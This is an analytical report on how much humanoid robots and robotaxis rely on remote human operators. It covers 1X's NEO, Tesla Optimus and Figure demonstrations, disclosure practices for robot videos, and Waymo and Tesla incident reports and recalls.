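Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before preorders opened. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) reports that an employee with a headset controlled the robot during her test, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that NEO did nothing autonomously. SMARTmania reports that, in what appears to be the same test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

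1X was open about using an operator in this test, unlike humanoid demonstrations that left the audience to guess whether there was one. Bernt Børnich, the company's founder and chief executive, told Stern that NEO would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped in 2026. He said the quality of its work would vary at first and improve quickly as data came in.

The test shows how large a change he was predicting, but not what the software could do, because NEO never ran autonomously in it. It also shows that software was not the only limit, since NEO was far slower than a person at these chores even with a human operator. A model that copied its operators perfectly would be slow too. Better hands might help. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensing and force control that 1X presented in July, but considers reliable autonomy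 the missing part.

Steve Crowe, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, argues in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (2025) that 1X should give remote operation a larger role. He points out that nobody has shown a humanoid doing the laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. He proposes selling NEO as a robot that cleaners and care workers operate remotely, which would bring in money and training data long before it could work alone. His proposal depends on operators becoming much faster or cheaper, because a customer who pays for an hour of remote folding could instead pay someone to come to the house and finish sooner.

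### What the world model changes

In January 2026, 1X announced software that could make the operators' recordings less important. In its press release, 1X (2026) claimed that NEO could now collect its own data and master new skills, where earlier humanoids had depended on data from human operators. A technical post by 1X (2026) explains the method:

1. The user gives an instruction, and the robot supplies an image from its cameras.
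2. A video model generates a short clip of NEO carrying out the instruction.
3. A second model works out which movements would produce the changes from frame to frame.
4. NEO performs those movements.

The video model has 14 billion parameters and learned from internet video how people and objects move. 1X then trained it on 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, followed by 70 hours of data from NEO, equivalent to less than two weeks of full-time work for one operator. The second model learned from 400 hours of robot recordings, including some of random movement with no task. 1X says other methods need tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

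If the method works in ordinary homes, 1X's robots could get most of their training from other sources and still stop needing remote operators. That would weaken 1X's case for recording customers' homes, although the company still plans to use data from the robots it builds.

In its published tests, 1X tried the model 30 times on each of several tasks, including ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and scrubbing a dish. It reported generally stable success but said that pouring and drawing remained difficult. 1X also compared three versions of the model, and only the full version ever succeeded at scrubbing, the hardest task in the comparison. Thirty attempts per task are too few to establish the reliability a household needs. A robot that succeeded all 30 times could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level, and an owner who asked for ten tasks a day could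 then see about one failure a day.

In another test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts when the model generated one clip, and in 45% when it generated eight and the robot carried out the best one. 1X does not give the number of attempts. If there were 30 under each condition, the 15-point gap would have a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could explain it. 1X notes that a person can choose the clip, though software could take over the choice. A remote employee who picked one of eight proposed clips would be assisting NEO rather than driving it, much as Motional's staff approve a path for a car.

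Speed is another limit. The two models together take 12 seconds to compute every five seconds of movement, so a two-minute chore would take nearly five minutes to compute. 1X wrote that for longer tasks the robot will need to check its progress and replan as it goes, a capability the company left to future work.

The press release quotes a 1X researcher who promises that users can turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". But in the TechCrunch article *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model*, a company spokesperson explained that the update doesn't let today's robots perform a new task right after receiving a video and a prompt. Self-teaching is also still a plan. 1X argues that a robot that sometimes succeeds can learn from its own attempts, but in a home, someone has to clean up after the failed ones.

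### NEO at the end of 2026

1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, in April 2026. 1X (2026) put the factory's capacity at 10,000 robots a year, with plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. The first robots went to the company's research laboratory and to home testing, which SMARTmania reports began with employees.

The company also claimed to have sold out its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch. Customers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit, so 10,000 reservations represent $2 million in deposits rather than $200 million in sales. The number of customers who keep their orders will depend partly on what the first owners report.

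heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still described NEO as "upcoming". He was writing about a video in which a detached NEO head, rejected at the factory, picks a film and starts it on a television. Some employees were using such heads to control their homes. The video shows useful conversation and software control, but nothing about housework.

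No deliveries had been confirmed by early December, so there were no owner reviews to check Børnich's forecast against. The testers at 1X may know how much NEO does without an operator, but the company has not published a figure. Employees are also unusual users because they know what the robot can do, can get it repaired easily and have a stake in its success. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* predicts that remote operators will control the first wave of robots part of the time, a more cautious forecast than Børnich's.

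### A stranger's view of the home

1X has promised to limit what its operators can do and see. An Expert cannot connect without the owner's permission. The owner can mark rooms that NEO must not enter, and the robot can blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. SMARTmania points out that face blurring still leaves letters on a table visible, and that the robot cannot clean a bathroom it is not allowed to enter.

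According to Gizmodo, 1X's website describes the Experts as "1X employees physically present in the USA". Moving some of the work abroad, as Waymo has done, would save 1X money, and the company will have more reason to consider it as its fleet grows.

Børnich told Stern that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract" to supply training data, because 1X can't improve the product without it. The company's written terms are milder. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes an FAQ in which 1X promises not to sell the data or build profiles from it, and lets owners opt out. Opting out stops 1X from using the data for training, but an Expert still has to see the room to work in it. If many owners opted out, 1X would lose much of the data that is supposed to make the Experts unnecessary.

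An owner who changes their mind may not be able to undo the training. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer and former official in the New York attorney general's office, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on sensitive data. She also warned that police with a warrant, lawyers with a subpoena or hackers might obtain recordings the owner thought were private.

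Robot vacuum cleaners have already caused a similar privacy problem. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed the homes of people who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labeled the pictures, and some workers shared them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. SMARTmania reports that iRobot and the labeling company called this a breach of contract. Consent and contracts had not protected the testers. NEO's cameras are at adult eye level and can follow people from room to room.

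TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 (39%) called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 409 (47%) were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Only 48 were happy with the training. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll can't measure public opinion, but it suggests that even people interested in gadgets see the data collection as a drawback.

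### Humanoids in factories and shops

Remote help is easier to accept in a factory, where the work is repetitive and the employer controls the workplace. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, announced a wheeled humanoid called AIR in November. A human operator controls the robot at the start of every job, so it does useful work from its first shift while the software learns from the recordings. The company claims AIR can typically do the task alone within a month. The operator then stays available for situations that are new to the robot.

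Embodied AI therefore accepts part of each view of human fallback. It treats the month of full control as temporary, but keeps a person for rare situations and sets no date for that to end. It gave no intervention rate for AIR. Its only performance figure is for an older two-armed machine, which handled cables for an electronics manufacturer with 98% reliability against a goal of 90%. At that reliability, a machine handling one cable a minute would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift. One operator could cover many machines if each failure took a minute to fix, but far fewer if a failure stopped the production line.

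XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, says that its IRON humanoid runs on an AI model inside the robot, without remote operation. It wants IRON to greet and guide customers in shops, which requires much less handling of objects than housework. Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed mass production to 2027 and had not announced a price or any customers. XPENG's claim describes how it designed the robot, and nobody outside the company has been able to check it in daily use.

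### Stopping safely, and counting failures

A robotaxi that loses its connection can pull over, but a two-legged humanoid may fall. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics walked on stage with a tray of equipment from the chipmaker Qualcomm and soon fell backward. Inc. Russia reports that Qualcomm blamed a connection failure that triggered the robot's safe-fall mode. A controlled fall may protect the machine and people a few steps away, but it would be dangerous on a staircase or next to a small child.

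1X has reduced this risk by making NEO light and soft. Neura's robot weighs about 80 kg and is 1.8 meters tall. If each robot's center of mass is at half its height, a falling NEO releases about a third as much energy as Neura's robot. 1X also blocks cooking at first, so NEO doesn't handle hot pans. In robotaxi terms, the company is restricting the operational design domain to tasks in which stopping is less likely to hurt anyone. Ironing, one of the tasks in the January tests, shows that such tasks are hard to identify, because a robot that freezes with a hot iron on a shirt can start a fire. An operator could lift the iron only if the connection still worked and someone was already watching.

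Safety will also be harder to measure, because housework has no equivalent of crash records and mileage. Nobody tracks how often people break plates or scorch shirts, and a count of chores would give watering a plant the same weight as carrying a pot of soup. A maker could still publish operator minutes per completed chore, the share of chores finished without help, and injuries and damage per 1,000 hours of work. Help would have to include any from the owner. Otherwise, a robot that left its owner to finish the laundry would look more autonomous than one that called an Expert.

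## Humanoid demonstrations with undisclosed operators

Unlike 1X in its NEO press test, some companies have shown humanoids in public without saying whether a person was controlling them. Viewers have therefore looked for clues such as hand gestures and stray equipment. Few people have used a humanoid, and many people, including investors, rely on such demonstrations to judge how soon robots will work without operators.

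A remote-controlled demonstration can still be good evidence about hardware. If a person can fold a shirt using a robot's arms, its motors, hands and cameras are good enough for the job, at least at that speed. But the demonstration doesn't show that software could do the same, because the operator did the seeing and planning. A failure is harder to interpret, since the robot, the operator's equipment or the connection could have caused it.

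Even with no operator, one successful demonstration shows only that the software succeeded once under those conditions. If the software completes a task in 10% of attempts, a company that films 20 attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one success to publish, but a buyer would mostly see failures.

### Three Optimus demonstrations

On January 15, 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, folding a black shirt at a table. His caption was "Optimus folds a shirt", according to The Independent's *Musk’s video of Tesla robot folding shirts has people questioning*. New Atlas' *Busted* points out that a glove used for remote control poked into the frame, a sign that a person was making the movements. About 30 minutes after the first post, according to Samaa TV, Musk added that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously". He also predicted that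 it would eventually not need a fixed table and a box with only one shirt in it.

Musk confirmed that the robot was not folding the shirt autonomously, but the evidence for how it was done comes from the glove. He quickly posted the correction, but separately from the video, so anyone who saw only a copy of the video would have missed it.

Tesla disclosed less at its "We, Robot" event in Burbank, California, on October 10, 2024. Optimus robots poured drinks for invited guests and played rock, paper, scissors with them. Musk did not mention remote operators in his webcast remarks, although one video appears to show a robot bartender telling a guest that it was "assisted by a human".

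Fortune (2024) reported that people in special suits had voiced and moved the robots, and concluded that the machines had shown no true artificial intelligence. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the event, who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions but that the robots had used AI to walk by themselves. One of them said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software.

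The use of operators is well supported, but the claim about walking comes from unnamed sources, and Tesla did not immediately comment. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, attended the event and said afterward that it had "fooled" him.

The third case is still unresolved. On December 6 and 7, 2025, Tesla showed Optimus at its Miami showroom, at an event it advertised as *The Future of Autonomy Visualized*. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a video in which a robot handing out water bottles knocks some off a desk, raises both hands toward its head and falls backward. Some viewers thought the robot was copying an operator who was taking off a virtual reality headset.

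The video shows the gesture and the fall, but not an operator. Tesla's use of operators in Burbank makes the viewers' explanation plausible. But Tesla has also trained its robots with workers wearing motion-capture suits and headsets, and software that learned from those recordings might copy a gesture workers made when they finished a session. Both explanations are speculative. Tesla could determine which is right from its control logs, but it did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

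### Figure's factory work and its livestream

The best-documented dispute over a humanoid at work concerns Figure AI, a California company, and the carmaker BMW. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Del Rey (2025) asked BMW for details for *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at a time, and that it was practicing outside production hours.

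By the end of March, the work had moved into production hours, but it still involved one robot doing one task, which was taking metal parts from a container and placing them on a fixture for other machines to weld. In a video of this work that Adcock posted, a second Figure robot stood idle. Wilson would not say whether several robots took turns.

Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions. Longport, an investor news site, later reported that the company strongly denied claims that its BMW project was falling short and that Adcock had threatened to sue the media involved. BMW Group has confirmed the partnership, announcing a successful trial of the Figure 02 robot at the plant. Several robots working in turn could loosely be called a fleet, but placing parts on a fixture is not "end-to-end operations" in the ordinary sense. In its account, BMW did not say how often anyone had to help the robot.

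Adcock answered a later challenge with much more evidence. In May 2026 Scott Walter, a robotics veteran, asked him to prove that Figure's robots could work an eight-hour shift autonomously. Adcock replied that they already did so every day and promised a livestream the next day, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026). In the livestream, according to TechRadar, three robots took turns picking up packages and sending them barcode down along a conveyor belt.

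Some viewers interpreted the robots' hand gestures as signs of human control. In The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock insists there was "absolutely no teleoperation". He says a robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages. Viewers can check this explanation against the footage, which makes it better than a bare denial. It isn't proof, though, because a person doing the same job for hours would also repeat movements.

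Adcock said the robots handled nearly 60,000 packages in about 50 hours. That is about one every three seconds, which matches the working speed he gave, so there can't have been many long stoppages. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives a company total of about 249,560 packages in 200 hours, a similar pace. If nobody intervened during the first 60,000 packages, the true intervention rate for this task is probably below one per 20,000 packages (at 95% confidence, if interventions are independent).

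A livestream makes it much harder to hide failures or speed up the footage, but viewers can't see whether someone is sending commands to the robots. Adcock says the software runs entirely on the robots. An outside observer could test this by cutting the robots' network connection and seeing whether they kept working.

The package count also leaves out errors. Adcock said the goal was to turn 90% of packages correctly for the barcode scanner. If the robots were still below that level, more than 6,000 of the first 60,000 packages went down the belt the wrong way up. In a real warehouse, a person or another machine would have to deal with them.

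### Between remote control and autonomy

A company can truthfully deny one kind of human help while using another. For example, Musk told investors in October 2025 that "nobody was controlling" an Optimus that had performed kung fu at a film premiere. He has also said that AI, rather than an operator, produced its martial arts moves. In neither statement did he say whether Optimus decided what to do or an employee started a routine the robot had practiced.

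The table lists the main possibilities. Companies can combine them, and they can select the best take whatever the control mode.

| Arrangement | What people do | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full remote control | Move the robot's body in real time | The hardware can do the task |
| Partial remote control | Control the arms and voice while software handles walking | The hardware can do the task and the software can walk |
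| Scripted motion | Program the movements in advance | The robot can make those movements without falling |
| Remote correction | Step in when the software makes a mistake | The software can do part of the task |
| Remote choice of task | Tell the robot what to do next | The software can perform each skill on command |
| Selection of the best take | Choose which recording to publish | The robot has succeeded at least once |
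| Continuous run without help | Set up the scene and watch | How often the software succeeds in that setting |

Scripted motion can look like independent behavior. In July 2026 the Greek news site Newsbeast reported on a staged Indonesian video of a humanoid that seemed to lose control and attack its colleagues. Many viewers believed it, but the robot's handlers had programmed the moves. A month earlier, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, performing a programmed spinning kick at a public show, kicked a small child who had walked into its path. A scripted robot may have excellent balance and still not react to people around it.

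Another Unitree robot shows that one video reveals little about reliability. On October 21, 2026, the company unveiled the H2-X with a video of it jumping from a platform about four meters high and doing a flip. The next day, at an event in Hangzhou, an H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The video may be genuine, but viewers don't know how many attempts the jump took.

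Remote operators are probably hardest to detect when they only correct the robot or choose its tasks, because software then makes most of the movements. Viewers would need to know how many times a person stepped in, and robotaxi companies keep the same kind of figure secret.

Some humanoid demonstration videos do not show a real robot. In 2026 the software company Qualia, a partner in a Google DeepMind robotics program, posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes, with a caption promising robots that work "on the floor, not in a demo". After viewers questioned the footage, founder Fabian Kerj admitted that "the humanoid is not a real robot", according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*.

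### What a viewer needs to know

*Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (Rosen, Tellex and Konidaris, 2020) offers a checklist for researchers. It recommends that they show the playback speed, mark cuts between attempts, give the number of attempts behind each success, and identify any supporting system, including hidden remote operation and scripted behavior. The three Brown University researchers criticize videos that they or their collaborators made. In one, an operator uses a distant robot to stack cups, but the video doesn't show how many tries it took.

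Viewers need to know the control mode to tell whether they are judging software or a person. They need to know the playback speed because a robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt looks useful in a video sped up tenfold. If they also know how many attempts it took to film one success, they can roughly estimate the success rate.

The checklist omits a fourth disclosure, which is whether the software was trained with the objects and room shown in the demonstration. A robot trained for weeks with one shirt on one table may fail with a sweater on a bed. This matters to a buyer as much as the control mode, because no maker can train its robot in every home before selling it.

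Research papers often leave out similar details. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, criticizes papers that report a success rate with little detail about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. It recommends publishing these details, along with statistical analysis and a description of the failures.

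### Labels in practice

Some makers display playback speed in their videos, but far fewer say how the robot is controlled. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small independent site Token Runner, checked ten videos from six humanoid makers on October 28, 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous. One from AGIBOT had a partial label, and five from Boston Dynamics, Unitree and UBTECH had no label. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X, because the video had no captions. None of the ten disclosed that a person was steering.

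Unitree had labeled another post "Fully Autonomous" in September, but it did not label the H2-X launch, which drew 14.7 million impressions on X. If companies use the label whenever they can, its absence is some evidence of human help. That evidence is weak because a company may not bother with labels, and a label is only the maker's own claim.

*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that labels help less than one might expect. The study surveyed 9,341 adults in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each participant watched 12 videos and was asked whether the footage was real, whether a person was operating the robot and what the robot could do. The real footage came from Nakajima's employer, the Robotics & AI Institute, which knew the right answers. With each video, a randomly chosen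 group saw text that disclosed any computer-generated imagery or remote operation and pointed out visual clues.

Without the text, participants judged remote operation correctly 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right about 64.7% of the videos with remote operation and 44.6% of those without it. If every wrong answer was the opposite choice, they suspected an operator in about 55% of the videos that didn't have one. Suspicion from online viewers, like those who doubted Figure's livestream, is therefore weak evidence of an operator. The result also complicates Nakajima's concern that the public mistakes remote control for autonomy, although asking people about operators may have made them more suspicious.

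Although the text contained the answer, it raised participants' accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, to about 55%, perhaps because many did not read it. A short label inside the picture might work better, and it would remain when other people reposted the video.

Participants also struggled to judge what the robots could do. Without the disclosure text, they were right 46.1% of the time about whether a robot could do its task outside a laboratory, and 27.9% of the time about the range of tasks it could do. Nakajima reports that disclosure improved these answers too.

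## Incident reports and operator studies on remote help

The most detailed public accounts of remote help come from investigations of crashes and traffic violations, because investigators can ask the company for its records. People watching a demonstration video can only guess what an operator did. The investigation reports describe four kinds of failure: a remote assistant gives a car a wrong answer, a remote driver crashes it, too many cars need answers at once, or a car makes a serious mistake without requesting help. The fourth kind has harmed Waymo the most, including through the loss of its access to California's freeways.

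### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, signals that Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

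Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, this time on the Waymo's side of the road, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

In this incident, the software performed better than the person advising it. It stopped the car for the bus and sent the right question, and it would probably have waited longer without a reply. The software is best able to check human advice when that advice is a suggested path, because the sensors can detect an obstacle. It has little basis for overruling an answer about whether a bus has its signals on, because it requests that answer when its own reading of the signals is uncertain.

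The assistant probably did not see an outdated image, one of the explanations Senator Markey's staff raised. The assistant was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's slower overseas centers, and the bus had been standing there while four cars passed. The assistant may have misread the picture or taken a cue from the other traffic, but NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers, who made the same mistake.

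Waymo's cars had already passed school buses without any bad advice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again before the bus turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, and that a stopped car could determine that it was in the bus's way and move on.

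Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, but passing incidents continued. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The January 12 incident, which also came after the update, shows that a remote assistant can reintroduce a violation that engineers have tried to remove from the software. It isn't known how many of the other incidents involved an assistant.

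### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

A remote driver controls the car directly, so the driver's mistakes directly affect how it moves. The newsletter Motorhead reviewed the written descriptions in Tesla's reports to NHTSA and found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. It judged Tesla to be at fault in all five. In four, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

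Two of the five crashes happened before January 22, 2026, while all of Tesla's public robotaxis still had a safety monitor in the car. So a monitor with a stop button was probably present both times the remote driver hit something. Having two people supervise can also cause problems, because each may expect the other to be watching.

These cases are hard to find in the crash database. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. In two of them, it did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, so a search by that field would find only three. The newsletter also found no remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. That supports what both companies told Senator Markey about their staff, but it doesn't show how often a remote assistant's advice contributed to a crash.

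Five of Tesla's 43 reported robotaxi crashes, about 12%, involved remote driving. Remote driving should account for a much smaller share of the distance, since Tesla calls it a last resort. Tesla's robotaxis had driven at least 2.8 million miles by the end of September 2026, based on estimates for journeys with and without monitors. Remote operators would have had to drive about 325,000 of those miles for their crash rate per mile to be no higher than the whole fleet's. At Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, that would take at least 32,500 hours, equivalent to about three people driving around the clock since the service opened.

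Remote operators therefore probably crash much more often per mile than the software does, though five crashes are too few to calculate a precise rate. This doesn't mean they are worse drivers, because they take over in awkward places where the software could not continue. The speed limit reduces the damage. Still, the figures suggest that moving a stuck car remotely is among the riskier things a robotaxi company can do. Tesla has not said how many of these moves succeed.

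### Too many requests at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may cross, then waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) explained what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

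The cars coped for the first few hours. Around 3 p.m. Waymo began sending some back to their depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. The fleet logged 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most 63, and Waymo knew of two cars that emergency responders had moved. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. A judge at the commission had asked how long the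 stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

Waymo also wrote that its cars recognized the dark traffic lights correctly in the vast majority of cases. Many of the requests were therefore precautionary. A remote check takes a few seconds on an ordinary day, but on December 20 these checks held up traffic. A company can staff for the average number of requests only if they arrive at different times, and a power cut causes all the cars to send them at once.

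Waymo's fixes aim to reduce the need for remote help. The company set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This fits the scaffolding view, since a failure of human help led engineers to remove some of the need for it. However, the fixes cover power cuts, and an earthquake or flood could cause a surge of different requests.

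At least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026. A mass stoppage alone doesn't show that remote staff were overloaded, because a network failure or a fault in shared software would look the same to bystanders.

### Cars that did not ask

On May 8, 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies, a small automotive news site, gives these details from one of two recall reports Waymo filed on November 19. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and Waymo finished this one on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

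A human driver would have remembered the officer. The car apparently acted on what its sensors detected at that moment, and with the intersection open, it had no reason to request remote help. The published accounts don't mention a request for help.

The other November recall concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo had already tried to fix once that year.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
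|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymos in the Phoenix area pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones six times |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo then pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars |
| July 29 | Freeway rides resume, starting in Phoenix |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents, including three cars near Burlingame on November 5 |
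| November 6 | A Waymo tries to pass a police traffic break in San Francisco; Waymo changes where its cars may drive, to reduce their exposure to closures |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public, and Waymo announces a pause on freeways in its other markets |
| November 19 | Waymo files the two recalls |

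In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the spring incidents, Waymo said a car might enter a construction zone at speed because the software failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones and still treated the closed lane as the safer choice.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco in May when their Waymo drove into roadworks. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Slade says that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up. Police chased the car, which left the highway and drove into a residential neighborhood. Slade recognized the danger, but the software does not slow the car down in response to a passenger's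 alarm.

The police had a similar problem on November 6, when a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break. Patrol cars were weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back so that officers could clear debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers and that the agency had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

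California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. So the state is asking for better software rather than more remote staff. Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or injury. It had not finished a remedy when it filed the recall, and as of early December it did not appear to have resumed driverless freeway trips anywhere.

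Waymo has gone back to putting specialists behind the wheel for its freeway tests. They watch constantly and can brake immediately. Waymo's remote assistants were available throughout, but the company did not offer them as a substitute.

### Why more assistants would not have caught these mistakes

Under remote assistance, a person looks only when the car's software requests help. The software must first detect a problem, so the cars that most need help may be the least likely to request it. The closed-lane and hand-signal incidents closely fit Koopman's warning about a car that needs help but doesn't request it.

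Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unfamiliar scenes and its software would mishandle 50 of them. The cars request help in 40 of those 50, and in 200 others that they would have handled correctly. Even if the assistants answer all 240 requests perfectly, the cars still mishandle the ten scenes in which they didn't request help. Doubling the number of assistants would shorten the wait for an answer but wouldn't prevent those ten mistakes.

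Waymo could make its cars ask for help more readily. They might then catch five of the ten, but perhaps also send several hundred extra requests about scenes they understood. Many cautious requests arriving at once can cause problems, as happened in San Francisco. Any level of caution Waymo chooses will therefore produce some unnecessary stops and some confident mistakes, and no staffing level can eliminate both.

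Detecting a hazard does not always trigger a request for help either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described cars that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop.

Speed makes the gap wider, because a car at 65 mph covers about 145 meters in five seconds. It would reach a row of cones before a remote assistant had read a question about them. The car could slow down or stop while it waited, but stopping in a freeway lane is also dangerous. Infobae notes that remote help is not always enough when conditions on a fast road change abruptly.

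The passengers and the police noticed what the software missed. A remote supervisor watching live video could have noticed it too, but not while watching dozens of cars at once. Giving police officers a direct way to stop a particular car would therefore help in some of these cases without constant monitoring, although the company would have to make sure that nobody else could use it.

Hogan predicts a very large number of such cases and expects engineers to solve them one at a time, "recall by recall". The freeway record gives some support to the prediction of many cases, since Waymo's cars were driving in closed lanes again about two months after the first repair. But roadworks are common, so the repeat failure may reflect the quality of one repair more than an endless supply of new situations.

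### Experiments on delay, attention and workload

Incident reports can't show whether a poor connection or a poor decision was to blame, but experiments can vary one thing at a time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based its warning about delay in remote driving on Stefan Neumeier and colleagues' *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019). In that study, 28 people drove a simulated car through several scenarios while the researchers delayed what the drivers saw. Their driving was already worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. Varying the delay from moment to moment did not consistently make their driving even worse.

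At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit a post that the operator believes is still ahead. Tesla has not published its delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether it contributed to the five crashes. A simulator also leaves out some difficulties of the real job, such as a poor camera angle, a waiting police officer or the fear of hurting someone.

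Someone who joins a scene late needs time to understand it. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a top-down view and estimated their speeds. The accuracy of their placements improved with clip length up to about seven to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

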